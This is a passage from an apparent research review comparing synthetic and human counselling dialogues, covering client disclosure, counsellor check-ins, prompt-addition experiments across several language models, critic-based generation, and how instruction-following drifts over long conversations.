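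KokoroChat's human chat sessions average 91 messages but only about 71 turns, because people often send two or three messages in a row. Halving the number of messages would therefore overstate the length of a session by about ten exchanges. Most synthetic dialogues don't have this problem because the speakers strictly alternate.

### When clients open up

Several prompts tell the client to start with brief answers and reveal more later. To see whether synthetic clients do this, Qi and Inaba divided each session into five equal stages and compared the length of the client's turns in each stage with that client's average over the session.

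In KokoroChat, clients' turns are short at first, get longer as the session develops, and shorten again towards the end, when the counsellor summarises and suggests more. AnnoMI has a similar pattern. In the synthetic datasets, clients' turns are generally longest at the start and then get shorter.

*PsyDial* pairs real counsellors with model-written clients, yet its curve resembles the synthetic ones. Real counsellors' turns were evidently not enough to make a model-written client open up gradually. GPT-4o based each client on a long post from someone asking for help online, and people tend to tell the whole story at once in such posts, which may have contributed.

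Qi and Inaba also had a model label what each client turn does. Short factual answers and brief acknowledgements such as "mm" make up 25% of client turns in KokoroChat and 28% in AnnoMI, but only 1% to 3% in the four fully synthetic datasets. Synthetic clients also express relief, gratitude or hope two to six times as often as human ones. Clients openly resist the counsellor in 1% to 2% of turns in the human sets and less often in the synthetic ones. CACTUS has the highest synthetic rate, at 0.8%, possibly because its prompts gave some clients a negative attitude.

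Some of the difference in short answers comes from how the datasets were made. KokoroChat clients can send "yes" as a separate message before a longer one, and AnnoMI records speech. A session with only eight exchanges also has little room for one-word replies. But session length can't explain the whole difference, because *PsyDial* sessions are as long as the human ones and only 6% of their client turns are short answers or acknowledgements.

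A bigger problem with the comparison is that the clients in the human dialogues may open up gradually because they know good sessions are supposed to go that way. In KokoroChat, the clients are counsellors playing a part, and in AnnoMI, they appear in demonstration videos. The curve fits what counsellors describe, but these datasets can't confirm that people in actual distress follow it.

Turn length is also only a rough guide to disclosure. In the printed CPsyCounD session, the client starts with irritation over the ownership of a friend's restaurant. The counsellor asks what past experiences this brings up, and the client mentions in their third message having once thought about suicide. That message is no longer than the one before it, and it complies with a rule that the client may reveal things only when asked. Neither a length curve nor a test of who raised the topic can detect a disclosure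 that comes too early. That would take a rule about pace that defines how early is too early.

### Check-ins

Neither set of labels has a category for check-ins. In the scheme that Gong and colleagues use, "Is that right?" would count as a question, or as part of a restatement if it came at the end of one. Qi and Inaba separate open from closed questions, but a check-in could be either. They also have a label for clients checking what the counsellor meant, which applies to about 2% of client turns in the two human sets and less than 1% in the synthetic ones. Finding out how often counsellors check in would require a new count.

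The two printed sessions can illustrate such a count, but they can't show how common check-ins are in either dataset. Together they have 18 counsellor turns, all ending in questions. None of those questions is about whether the counsellor has understood the client correctly or how the client is finding the session, so on a strict definition there are no check-ins.

A looser definition of a check-in might include questions about what the client thinks of a proposal. The PsyDTCorpus session would then have two check-ins, in the seventh and tenth counsellor turns. The test suggested earlier for "periodic" check-ins requires at least one in every run of six counsellor turns, so the session would still fail because the first six have none.

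The CPsyCounD session passes only if the counsellor's question in the third turn, "How are you feeling now?", counts as a check-in, because otherwise some run of six turns contains none. The client takes it as a question about the restaurant dispute and answers that they feel sad and helpless, which suggests that it isn't a check-in. Two careful people could disagree about this, so a group that wants to publish a check-in rate should first have at least two people label a sample and report how often they agree.

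The same session shows why check-ins are useful. In the seventh turn, the counsellor asks what the client expects from an ideal married life, though the client has not mentioned marriage. The client answers as if the question followed naturally. The counsellor then says "I understand" and asks whether the client is ready to go on.

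## What changes when only the prompt changes

The datasets compared so far differ in their models, client material and prompts, so it is hard to tell what any single instruction did. Some groups have kept the model fixed and changed only the prompt. Their results suggest that it is harder to vary what the counsellor does through prompting than to change when the client starts to feel better, although the difference is smaller on newer models.

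### Five additions to one prompt

Gong and colleagues started with their prompt for crisis-line scripts, in which GPT-4o wrote both speakers. They wrote five additions to the prompt, each meant to bring the scripts closer in one respect to ESConv, the human chats with trained peer supporters. For each addition, they generated 100 sessions with the original prompt and 100 with the addition included. A model labelled the emotion in every client turn, and a fixed mapping turned each label into a distress score between 0 and 1.

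The first addition is an instruction that the client should not recover just because the conversation is nearly over, that relief should build over several turns, and that some distress may remain at the end. With this addition, the client's first low-distress turn came 38% of the way through the session, up from 26%. In the human chats in ESConv, it comes at 56%.

The second addition is meant to increase variety between sessions. It gives each session one or two randomly drawn circumstances, such as a problem that can't be solved in one conversation or a client with few ways of coping. Gong and colleagues sorted each session's distress curve into one of five shapes, including early resolution, late recovery and unresolved distress. With the addition, the most common shape's share of sessions fell from 42% to 36%, compared with 30% in ESConv. The distance between the scripts' mix of shapes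 and ESConv's fell from 0.083 to 0.041, where 0 means identical. Random circumstances probably work better than a fixed request for variety would, because a model that writes each session separately has no access to the others.

Some improvements are too small for 100 sessions to confirm. Positive endings rose from 53% to 58%, but two batches of 100 sessions from the same prompt would differ by at least five points about half the time. Gong and colleagues mark this result as only a partial improvement and acknowledge the small sample.

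### An instruction that barely changed the counsellor

The third addition is closest to the rules on questions and reflections. It begins "Do not default to validation or reassurance on every turn" and instructs the model to use a varied mix of questions, reflections of feeling, restatements, information, suggestions and affirmation. The two most common strategies covered 79.8% of counsellor turns without the addition and 78.5% with it. The figure for ESConv is about 44%, or 34.6% as Gong and colleagues calculate it. On either figure, the addition closed less than 4% of the gap with ESConv.

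In the experiment, evenness rose from 0.62 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means that all eight of the study's strategy labels are equally common. If the counsellor had fully complied and used the six listed strategies equally often, evenness would have been 0.86, close to ESConv's 0.89, and the top two strategies would have covered 33% of turns.

The prompt's wording may partly explain this. About half of the counsellor turns in the group's scripts mainly affirm, so a model could obey the instruction not to affirm in every turn without changing anything. The prompt also asks for a varied mixture but gives no proportions. The group inserted the new text directly after an instruction to validate the client's feelings, which encourages affirmation. A numerical limit, such as affirming in at most three of any ten turns, might have worked better, but the group did not test one.

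Giving each turn a single label may also hide some change, such as new questions in turns still labelled as affirmation. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt let models combine strategies within a turn. Most of the models often used affirmation, reflection of feeling, questions and suggestions. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, asked questions and made suggestions more often than the human supporters did.

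### How well the counsellor's move predicts the client's next state

The fourth addition is an instruction for the client to react to the counsellor. A warm, well-attuned message may ease the client's distress a little, and a detached or formulaic one may leave it unchanged or make it worse. To test whether clients became more responsive, Gong and colleagues measured the link between the counsellor's latest move and the client's next state, which they call coupling. They used conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the counsellor's move improves a prediction of the client's next state when the current state is already known.

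Suppose a set of dialogues contains 200 moments when the client is highly distressed. The counsellor reflects at 100 of them and gives advice at the other 100, and the client's next turn is calmer in 100 of the 200 cases. If 50 of the calmer turns follow reflections and 50 follow advice, knowing the counsellor's move doesn't help you predict whether the client's next turn will be calmer, and the measure is 0 bits. If all 100 follow reflections, you can predict this perfectly from the move, and the measure is 1 bit. If 60 follow reflections and 40 follow advice, the chance of a calmer turn is 60% after a reflection and 40% after advice, compared with 50% overall. The measure is then 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5), or about 0.03 bits.

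The measure is conditional because it compares only moments at which the client starts from the same level of distress. The full version uses three levels of distress and eight strategies. It also corrects for chance, since random variation makes any small sample look slightly informative. To make this correction, the group shuffles the counsellor turns among moments with the same client state and subtracts the average score of the shuffled data. The stricter version shuffles only within the same fifth of the session, because sessions in which advice and recovery both come late would otherwise look responsive even if neither depended on the other.

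With the stricter correction, the counsellor's strategy gives 0.039 bits in ESConv, equivalent to a split of about 62 to 38 in the example above. In GPT-4o's scripts it gave 0.007 bits (55 to 45), and adding the text to the prompt raised this to 0.013 (57 to 43). The counsellor's emotion gives 0.019 bits in ESConv, while in GPT-4o's scripts the added text raised it from 0.001 to 0.002. Only the emotion figure tests the added text directly, because the text never mentions strategies.

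Gong and colleagues count both results as failures. This is slightly harsh for the strategy result, which closed about 19% of the gap, more than the 15% bar they use for turn-level measures when describing the other models. But the change is very small, at 0.006 bits, and they give no error margins for it.

A model could also follow the instruction without raising the score. The rest of the prompt specifies a gentle, nonjudgmental counsellor, so a client who would react badly to a detached message rarely receives one.

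A high score does not prove responsiveness either. The CACTUS scripts, which GPT-4o also wrote, reach 0.040 bits for strategy, level with ESConv. Gong and colleagues attribute this to a single model writing both speakers from a plan. If the plan puts a technique just before the client's change of mind, the technique will predict the change. CACTUS differs from the group's own scripts in other ways too, but its score suggests that a plan in the prompt can produce coupling that a general request for responsiveness does not.

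The fifth addition to the prompt is an instruction to lower the client's distress slightly whenever the counsellor's message addresses the client's concern. Distress fell by 0.009 per counsellor turn both with and without it, compared with 0.041 in the human chats in ESConv. No prompt could have produced an average fall of 0.041 at the requested length. A script of 60 to 80 messages has roughly 27 to 37 client turns, excluding automatic messages, so a fall of that size between client turns would total more than 1 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The larger fall is possible in ESConv because its chats are about half as long or less.

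### The same additions on newer models

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each cell below, the first figure comes from the original prompt and the second from the prompt with the relevant addition.

| Measure | ESConv | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions ending positive (%) | 67.3 | 53 → 58 | 70 → 71 | 64 → 71 | 44 → 51 |
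| Position of first low-distress turn | 0.56 | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| Share of improvement in the final fifth | 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.52 |
| Later client turns still at low distress (%) | 53.4 | 40.7 → 46.4 | 16.8 → 19.7 | 19.6 → 27.7 | 24.0 → 27.1 |
| Commonest curve shape (%) | 30 | 42 → 36 | 72 → 60 | 56 → 51 | 51 → 50 |
| Distance from ESConv's mix of shapes | 0 | 0.083 → 0.041 | 0.534 → 0.497 | 0.304 → 0.197 | 0.348 → 0.265 |
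| Two commonest strategies (%) | 34.6 | 79.8 → 78.5 | 66.6 → 65.6 | 75.3 → 70.0 | 71.9 → 68.5 |
| Evenness of strategies | 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.65 → 0.71 |
| Strategy coupling (bits) | 0.039 | 0.007 → 0.013 | 0.010 → 0.009 | 0.009 → 0.012 | 0.011 → 0.008 |
| Emotion coupling (bits) | 0.019 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.005 → 0.002 | 0.009 → 0.008 |
| Fall in distress per counsellor turn | 0.041 | 0.009 → 0.009 | 0.009 → 0.009 | 0.012 → 0.012 | 0.009 → 0.009 |

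Gong and colleagues conclude that detailed prompting can control the overall course of a session but not how one turn responds to another. The results support the claim about turns reasonably well, since none of the three newer models closed even 15% of the gap in coupling or in relief per turn. Whether prompting can control the overall course depends on the model. The first six rows describe the emotional course of whole sessions. By the group's own marking, GPT-4o improved on all six, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on four, Gemini 3.1 Pro on three and GPT-6.1 Sol on two.

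With GPT-6.1 Sol, the recovery instruction made one measure worse by moving the first low-distress turn from 0.59, close to the human 0.56, to 0.43. Without the instruction, the model left 81% of the improvement to the final fifth of the session. Telling it to let relief build gradually spreads the improvement out, but also makes the first low-distress turn come earlier. The same text delayed recovery in GPT-4o and sped it up in GPT-6.1 Sol, so a group that switches models can't assume its old corrections will still help.

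The strategy mix doesn't fit the contrast between sessions and turns very well either. A counsellor can vary strategies over a session without responding to anything the client says, yet the mix hardly changed in GPT-4o or GPT-6.1 Sol. It changed somewhat more in the other two models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro closed about a quarter of the gap in evenness. The reason may be that timing the recovery takes a few decisions per session, while the strategy mix depends on dozens of small choices, each of which the model's habits can influence.

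Changing the model often had a bigger effect than changing the prompt. With the original prompt, the two most common strategies made up a share of counsellor turns that was 13 percentage points lower for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-4o. Adding the instruction changed GPT-4o's share by a tenth as much. But newer models weren't closer to human chats in every respect. Even before anything was added to the prompt, GPT-4o's mix of distress curves was much closer to ESConv's than any newer model's was. In Gong and colleagues' earlier scripts from GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the choice of model also affected the client's emotional course far more than the topic or the requested length did.

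### Personas, reflections and lists of moves

Prompts can change what a model does in a single reply. For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered either with its default behaviour or in the persona of a friend or a therapist. Both personas gave more comfort than the default. The friend agreed more often with the poster's view of what had happened and who was to blame, and offered fewer new perspectives, while the therapist did the reverse. A persona seems to give the model a whole style to adopt, which may be easier than balancing six strategies. Because these were single replies, the model also had no earlier turns of its own to imitate.

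Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, compared two prompts over whole sessions. GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor in Japanese role-plays of ten exchanges, with either a minimal instruction or a structured prompt that required two reflections before every question. Fifteen counselling experts, who did not know which prompt was used, rated the sessions with the structured prompt higher for partnership, empathy, drawing out the client's reasons for change, and overall quality.

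This result is more favourable to detailed prompts, but nobody counted the reflections and questions, so whether the model followed the rule is unknown. Even if the model followed it perfectly, the ratio of reflections to questions might not be 2:1, because two reflections in the same turn count as one. The structured prompt also led the session from the present concern through a desired future to possible next steps, and that sequence alone may explain the higher ratings. Each prompt produced only six sessions.

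A list of options may not be enough to change a counsellor model's choices. *Move by Move* found that three recent models asked far more probing questions than human clinicians did. Adding descriptions of ten therapeutic moves to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, had little effect. When the models could call the same moves as tools before replying, their average deviation from the clinicians roughly halved. This makes the failure of the strategy instruction in Gong's experiment less surprising, because it also listed options without requiring the model to choose one explicitly.

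### Adding strategies, reasoning or a critic

Mandal and colleagues compared four ways of prompting GPT-4o to write whole sessions. All four include the group's full set of rules for counsellor and client, so the comparison can show what other techniques add to the rules, but not what the rules themselves achieve.

The plain version of the prompt supplies the rules and the client material. The guided version adds counselling strategies that another model extracted from the real session behind the client material. GPT-4o, which writes the dialogues, may use the strategies that fit and ignore the rest. In the reasoning version, GPT-4o also writes a short justification for every turn, based on the conversation so far and the client material.

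The fourth version adds a critic to guided prompting:

1. GPT-4o writes a complete session.
2. A second agent receives the session, the client material, the strategies and the rules. It lists faults and suggests improvements, but may not rewrite anything.
3. The first agent receives its old session, the criticism and the rules, and writes a complete new session of at least 40 turns.

The last two steps can run up to three times. Three rounds produce four full sessions and three critiques, and only the last session is kept. In the published prompts for the version that uses only a client profile, the message to the critic mistakenly opens with a request to generate a session, although the critic's standing instructions are to review one.

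GPT-4o then scored the results on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, where 6 is the highest mark. The table shows the scores on six of the scale's items for the versions that received both the client profile and the client graph.

| Version | Understanding | Interpersonal | Collaboration | Guided discovery | Focus | Strategy | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.71 | 6.00 | 5.29 | 4.21 | 4.03 | 4.00 | 40.0 |
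| Guided | 4.34 | 5.97 | 5.13 | 4.34 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 39.8 |
| Guided, with reasoning | 4.42 | 6.00 | 5.39 | 4.32 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 30.7 |
| One round of criticism | 4.50 | 6.00 | 5.21 | 4.42 | 4.00 | 4.03 | 41.9 |
| Two rounds | 4.58 | 6.00 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.00 | 4.03 | 44.2 |
| Three rounds | 4.53 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.21 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 43.3 |

The group chose the guided version, even though its understanding score was the lowest of all 18 combinations of input and method. They judged the differences in scores too small to matter and decided largely on cost and length. The critic more than doubled the cost of generation without a clear gain. Written reasoning nearly doubled the cost and made the sessions shorter, although clinicians in early tests had preferred longer ones.

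### Scores with no room to move

Rejecting the critic because of its cost is reasonable if the aim is a higher score. But the critic was meant to improve compliance with the rules, and the judge is given only the transcript and the criteria for a clinical skill, not the rules.

Some of the scores had little room to rise. Interpersonal effectiveness was already 5.97 out of 6 before any criticism, so it would have looked the same even if the critic had halved the number of counsellor turns ending in a question.

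Scores for focus and strategy stay at about 4, below the maximum. This may be because the judge's prompt requires a score of 4 or lower for any deficiency, "no matter how minor", so a session with one small flaw and a session with several can easily receive the same score.

The scores that do change are hard to interpret. With only the graph as input, collaboration fell from 5.26 without a critic to 5.18, 4.97 and 4.71 after one, two and three rounds of criticism. Repeated rewriting may have made the sessions worse, or the critic may have enforced the rule that the client must raise a difficulty before agreeing to any suggestion. Enforcing that rule would add friction, which a judge could easily score as less collaboration even though the sessions followed the rules better.

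Session length is the only figure in the comparison that corresponds directly to a stated rule, the minimum of 40 turns. Average length rose from about 40 turns to between 42 and 45 after criticism, so the critic may well have improved compliance with this rule. The judge's scores barely reflect whether sessions meet this minimum. When Mandal and colleagues gave the guided prompt to Llama 3.3 with the same input, its sessions averaged 27 turns but still scored 5.95 for interpersonal effectiveness, 4.00 for focus and 3.97 for strategy, almost the same as GPT-4o's.

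The group prints two excerpts from the final dataset, which it generated without the critic. Of the 24 counsellor turns in them, 22 (92%) end in a question. That is well above the rate in either of the Chinese datasets whose closing questions researchers have counted, though two excerpts can't represent 760 sessions. Each excerpt has exactly one turn that doesn't end in a question, so both technically follow the rule against ending every turn with one. Check-ins also cluster in one excerpt, where the counsellor asks what the client thinks of a proposal in four of the last six turns.

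The clients don't always raise a difficulty first, either. One answers a suggestion with "Yeah, it makes sense" and only then wonders what to do with it. The other calls an exercise doable before worrying about procrastination. A critic given the rules might have caught all of this. Counting the closing questions before and after each round would have shown whether it did, with almost no extra work.

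## Whether instructions hold as the conversation grows

A counsellor model that keeps its replies short at turn 3 may be writing paragraphs by turn 40. Researchers call this gradual weakening of an instruction "drift". An overall compliance rate can't show drift, because a model that obeys a word limit for 15 turns and ignores it for the last five scores the same as one with five scattered lapses. Most measurements of drift come from general chatbots with simple rules, such as answering in French. There is much less evidence from counselling, and it consists mainly of failures that one group described but did not count.

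### From eight exchanges to fifty

*Llama 2* (2023), the report on an early family of open chat models, says the models tended to stop following their first instruction after a few turns. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own standing instruction, talk to each other for eight exchanges. To test compliance at a given point, they replaced the latest incoming message with a standard question and had a program score the answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French. In 200 conversations with the largest Llama 2 model, compliance fell gradually. The tested chatbot also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the other's replies.

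Newer tests run longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on rules drawn from real users' requests, with a model judge checking every reply over 50 exchanges. With one rule, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first exchange and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the rules were added one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% with one rule but 25% with three. Counselling prompts often contain a dozen rules, so accuracy with them probably falls by more than it did with a single rule.

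*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open models on 28 rules and scored only the last reply of each conversation. When the rule appeared once, at the start, and the earlier replies were ordinary text, Llama 3 70B complied in 63% of tests at 10 exchanges (which the paper calls turns), 53% at 25 and 49% at 50. A 40-turn counselling session has 20 exchanges, so it would fall between 10 and 25, where this model's compliance fell the most.

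*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports the general test that comes closest to simulating a client. The test used 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four model judges rated how strongly the latest segment showed 18 symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders of the role, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first segment to 7.6 in the last. The four models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so drift is not confined to old models.

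Some of that fall may occur because the judges read only the latest four turns, and a student who has already described the lost homework and the missed deadline has fewer symptoms left to mention. But scores stayed much higher when the model received specific corrections, so a lack of new symptoms does not explain the whole fall.

### Why an instruction weakens

Researchers have proposed three reasons why a model may stop following an early instruction as the conversation grows: its attention to the instruction weakens, it imitates its own earlier turns, and it returns to patterns learned in training. All three could happen in the same conversation.

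Li and colleagues tracked how much attention a smaller Llama 2 model gave its instruction in 12 conversations. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The instruction's share of attention stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one exchange to the next. Their published plot covers only one of the model's many attention heads, and they acknowledge that drift and falling attention occurring together doesn't prove that one causes the other.

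Experiments that add attention to the instruction come closer to testing what causes drift. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) includes an eight-turn test in which a small model had to keep writing in French. It did so throughout 78% of conversations normally, and throughout 84% to 91% with extra attention to the instruction. With 32 conversations per condition, these differences are not statistically significant. Even a clear gain would leave some doubt, because extra attention could compensate for drift that had another cause.

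The evidence for imitation is stronger, because Robinette and colleagues controlled the conversation history directly. They edited the chatbot's earlier replies in ready-made conversations so that either all obeyed the rule or all broke it. The table gives Llama 3 70B's compliance on its next reply, as a percentage. In each cell, the first figure is for 10 exchanges and the second for 50.

| Earlier replies | Rule never stated | Rule stated once, at the start | Rule in every user message |
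|---|---|---|---|
| All obey the rule | 51 → 59 | 83 → 78 | 92 → 85 |
| Unedited | 38 → 35 | 63 → 49 | 75 → 61 |
| All break the rule | 17 → 9 | 59 → 16 | 76 → 31 |

When the history was edited so that earlier replies followed the rule, the model complied in 59% of the longest tests, even though nobody had told it the rule. For rules about style, such as starting every reply with a certain word, it complied in 58%, compared with 3% when the history was unedited. The model evidently inferred the rule from what looked like its own replies. Conversely, after 49 replies that broke the rule, it complied only 31% of the time, even though the message it was answering contained the rule.

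Distance from the instruction doesn't easily explain this, since there was hardly any in that last case. But earlier replies that don't follow a rule don't always prevent the model from following it later. When Canaverde and colleagues replaced an old rule with a new one, compliance returned to its first-exchange level even at exchange 41, after dozens of replies that had followed other rules. It then fell faster than it had at the start. The results may differ because the history in the test by Robinette's group gave the chatbot repeated examples of ignoring the same rule to copy, while the earlier replies in Canaverde's test came before anyone had asked for the new rule. This is only a guess, because the models also differ.

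Trained habits would explain which rules fade most. With an unedited history, Llama 3 8B's compliance with style rules fell from 19% at 10 exchanges to 6% at 50, the same rate as at 50 exchanges with no rule. Compliance with the other rules, most of which ban a word or a letter, fell only from 71% to 65%. A model often avoids a banned word by accident, but it rarely starts a reply with "Yeet" unless asked. However, the unedited history also breaks most style rules, so the model could get the same result by imitating it.

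Leins and colleagues left out simulated students with mild or no ADHD because earlier work had found little drift in them. That finding is also consistent with models returning to their usual way of talking, since these characters already talk more like a model. But they also start low on the symptom scale, so their scores have less room to fall. If models do return to habit, simulated counselling clients would be especially prone to drift, because a reluctant, disorganised, sceptical person is very unlike a helpful assistant.

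### How one closing question leads to another

Suppose a prompt allows the counsellor to end at most half of its turns with a question. The sleepless client from the earlier examples says she goes back over meetings at night, and the counsellor replies, "You can't put them down, even in bed." She agrees and adds that she sometimes gets up to reread her notes. The counsellor answers, "You want proof that you got it right. What do you look for?" One of its two turns so far has ended with a question, which is within the limit.

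The client says she looks for anything stupid she said. The counsellor writes, "That sounds exhausting. What counts as stupid?" She says it's anything the others wouldn't need to ask. The counsellor replies, "It's hard to feel behind. Who do you compare yourself with?"

Three of the four counsellor turns now end in a question. The second turn set a pattern of a short remark followed by a question, and each later turn adds another example to the history. The client's first two turns gave the counsellor something to reflect on, but after that she only answers what she is asked, and the natural response to a bare answer is another question. The counsellor's reflections have also turned into stock sympathy.

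Whether a single lapse leads to more seems to depend on the model. Robinette and colleagues inserted one rule-breaking reply into a history that otherwise followed the rules, let the model write the next four replies itself, and scored the one after that. At 25 exchanges, Llama 3 70B complied 81% of the time, compared with 82% when the whole history followed the rules. Gemma 2 27B's compliance fell from 68% to 34%, and from 66% to 9% on style rules alone.

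The planted reply may only partly explain Gemma's collapse. In another version of the test, a second model rewrote every rule-breaking reply, including the planted one, so that the history obeyed the rule again, but compliance rose only to 41%. A reminder of the rule after each lapse, with the bad reply left in place, raised it to 78%. Gemma may have been returning to its usual style as soon as it wrote its own replies, whether or not it had a bad example to copy.

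The counselling studies covered so far include no comparable test, and their question counts are averages over whole sessions. Splitting those counts by position in the session would show whether closing questions become more common. Comparing the counsellor's next turn after it asks a question with its next turn after it offers a reflection would also help. However, some clients attract more questions than others, which would make the counsellor seem to be imitating its own earlier turns.

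### Does drift level off?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower. It measures drift as the difference between a model's next-token predictions and those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a chattier style. The difference fluctuated over eight turns but did not keep growing.

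They then fitted a line to the changes between turns. If *D* is the current difference, the line is

change = *a* + *bD*.

When *b* is negative, large differences tend to shrink and small ones to grow, so the line predicts a resting level at *D* = −*a*/*b*, where the change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. Reminders lowered this to 17.6, but for Llama 3.1 70B the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

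A negative *b* is weak evidence of a pull towards a resting level. If *D* varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one, and the fitted *b* would be about −1. Three of the six published fits are within 0.05 of that. A steady rise in *D* can also produce a negative *b* in a short run. If *D* rises every turn by half the standard deviation of the random variation, the expected *b* over eight turns is still about −0.5, and the formula gives a resting level near the value at turn 6, even though *D* is rising without limit.

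It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a level that exists. Suppose a counsellor ends a turn with a question 95% of the time if their previous turn ended with one, and 5% of the time if it didn't. Starting from a turn without a question, the chance of a closing question is 5% on the next turn, 28% after eight turns and 44% after twenty, and it levels off at 50%. Anyone who stopped counting after eight turns would see a steady decline in compliance, and a counselling session of ordinary length would end before the rate levelled off.

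Leins and colleagues found no levelling off by turn 28. The student's score dropped by roughly 8 points between the first two segments and then by about 2.4 points per segment until the end. At that rate it would have reached zero within another 13 turns or so. Neither this score nor any compliance rate can fall below zero, so any decline must eventually stop. For counselling, it is more useful to know how low compliance gets within 20 to 40 exchanges than whether it levels off.

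Researchers could separate the two accounts by testing one rule over conversations of 100 exchanges or more and checking compliance at every turn. Half the conversations would start with ten replies that follow the rule and half with ten that break it, and the model would write the rest. If compliance drifts toward a single level, both halves should converge on it. If it decays steadily, it should keep falling in the first half and show no recovery in the second. A third possibility is that each half stays near where it started because the model keeps copying its earliest replies. The tests by Robinette and colleagues hint at this, since the gap between histories that followed the rule and those that broke it grew from 24 percentage points at 10 exchanges to 61 at 50. But their histories followed or broke the rule throughout, so the tests could not show whether the model would recover.

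### Counselling role-plays that would not end

In the role-play sessions of Gong and colleagues, some clients slipped into the counsellor's role, and sessions often ran to the 150-turn cap. Both failures look like drift, but they give no rates for either. The role-play sessions in their main controlled set average about 46 turns, so at most 31% of them can have reached the cap. By "often", they may therefore mean a substantial minority of sessions, or they may be describing trial runs that they didn't keep.

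Gong and colleagues suggest that the client model stayed in its role less well as the history grew. But their program sent both models their full prompts again at every turn. In the client's prompt, the twelve rules came after the conversation so far, immediately before the new message, so distance from the rules can't explain why a client would ignore them. The sentence telling the model it is a person in crisis came before the history, so it moved further from the new message as the session went on. Moving that sentence below the history would be an easy way to test whether its position matters.

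Imitation may explain the role confusion better. The prompt presents both speakers' messages as a single block of text, so it gives the client model as many examples of counselling as of being a client. Li's chatbots picked up each other's instructions from this kind of exposure alone. These models also normally offer support, which makes the client model more likely to act as the counsellor.

The sessions that would not end are weaker evidence of drift, because the published prompts give the models little reason to stop. The prompts include the turn number but no target length, although some of the group's settings did ask for a particular range. The client is told to doubt suggestions, avoid jumping to solutions and stay with the emotion, while the counsellor is told to ask follow-up questions that move the conversation forward. Two models that follow these instructions could talk indefinitely,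 so a session that reaches the cap may be a sign of compliance. Ending sessions sooner would require an instruction about when to close, or a program that closes the session for the models.

Script generation is different because the model receives the prompt only once, so the rules get further away with each message it writes. Drift could therefore explain why some scripts missed their target length before the group added an explicit structure, but a model can also miss a length target because it miscounts or doesn't plan for it.

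### Restating, reminding and steering

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeating an instruction at the end of a crowded prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. The gains are smaller in long conversations. Putting the rule in every user message raised Llama 3 70B's compliance at 50 exchanges by 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on the conversation history. Gemma 7B improved very little, and it did slightly worse when the earlier replies had followed the rule.

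Leins and colleagues varied the content and timing of reminders. Some conversations received a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, and others the full description of the student again. These messages came either on a fixed schedule or whenever the symptom score had moved too far from its starting point. In a final version, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and wrote a specific correction, for example to show more restlessness. Each message stayed in the history for only one reply.

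| Message to the model playing the student | First score | Last score | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

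Intervening only after the model drifted was no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. The content of the messages mattered more than their timing, though the figure for specific corrections probably overstates their benefit, because the corrections were based on the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. The effect of a single message wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by 0.8 points on average in segments that followed a full description and fell by 5.2 in other segments, although the second figure includes the steep early drop.

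This suggests that, in counselling role-play, resending the same prompt every turn can be improved on. A program could add a line about what has gone wrong, such as "Your last three turns ended in questions, so reflect this time." Nobody in these studies tried this with a counsellor, but a program can count closing questions much more easily than symptoms of ADHD.

When a model writes a whole dialogue as a script, nobody can step in partway through, so Gong and colleagues put reminders in the prompt. In one, labelled for message 30, they tell the model that it is only halfway and should keep exploring. In another, they tell it to begin thinking about closure at message 50. Both reminders are in the prompt from the start, so they work only if the model keeps track of which message it has reached. Requiring it to number every message probably helps. The group didn't test the reminders separately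 from the rest of the structure, so their contribution is unknown. Reminders could also set conduct rules. For instance, one at message 30 could tell the model to ask no questions in the next few counsellor turns.

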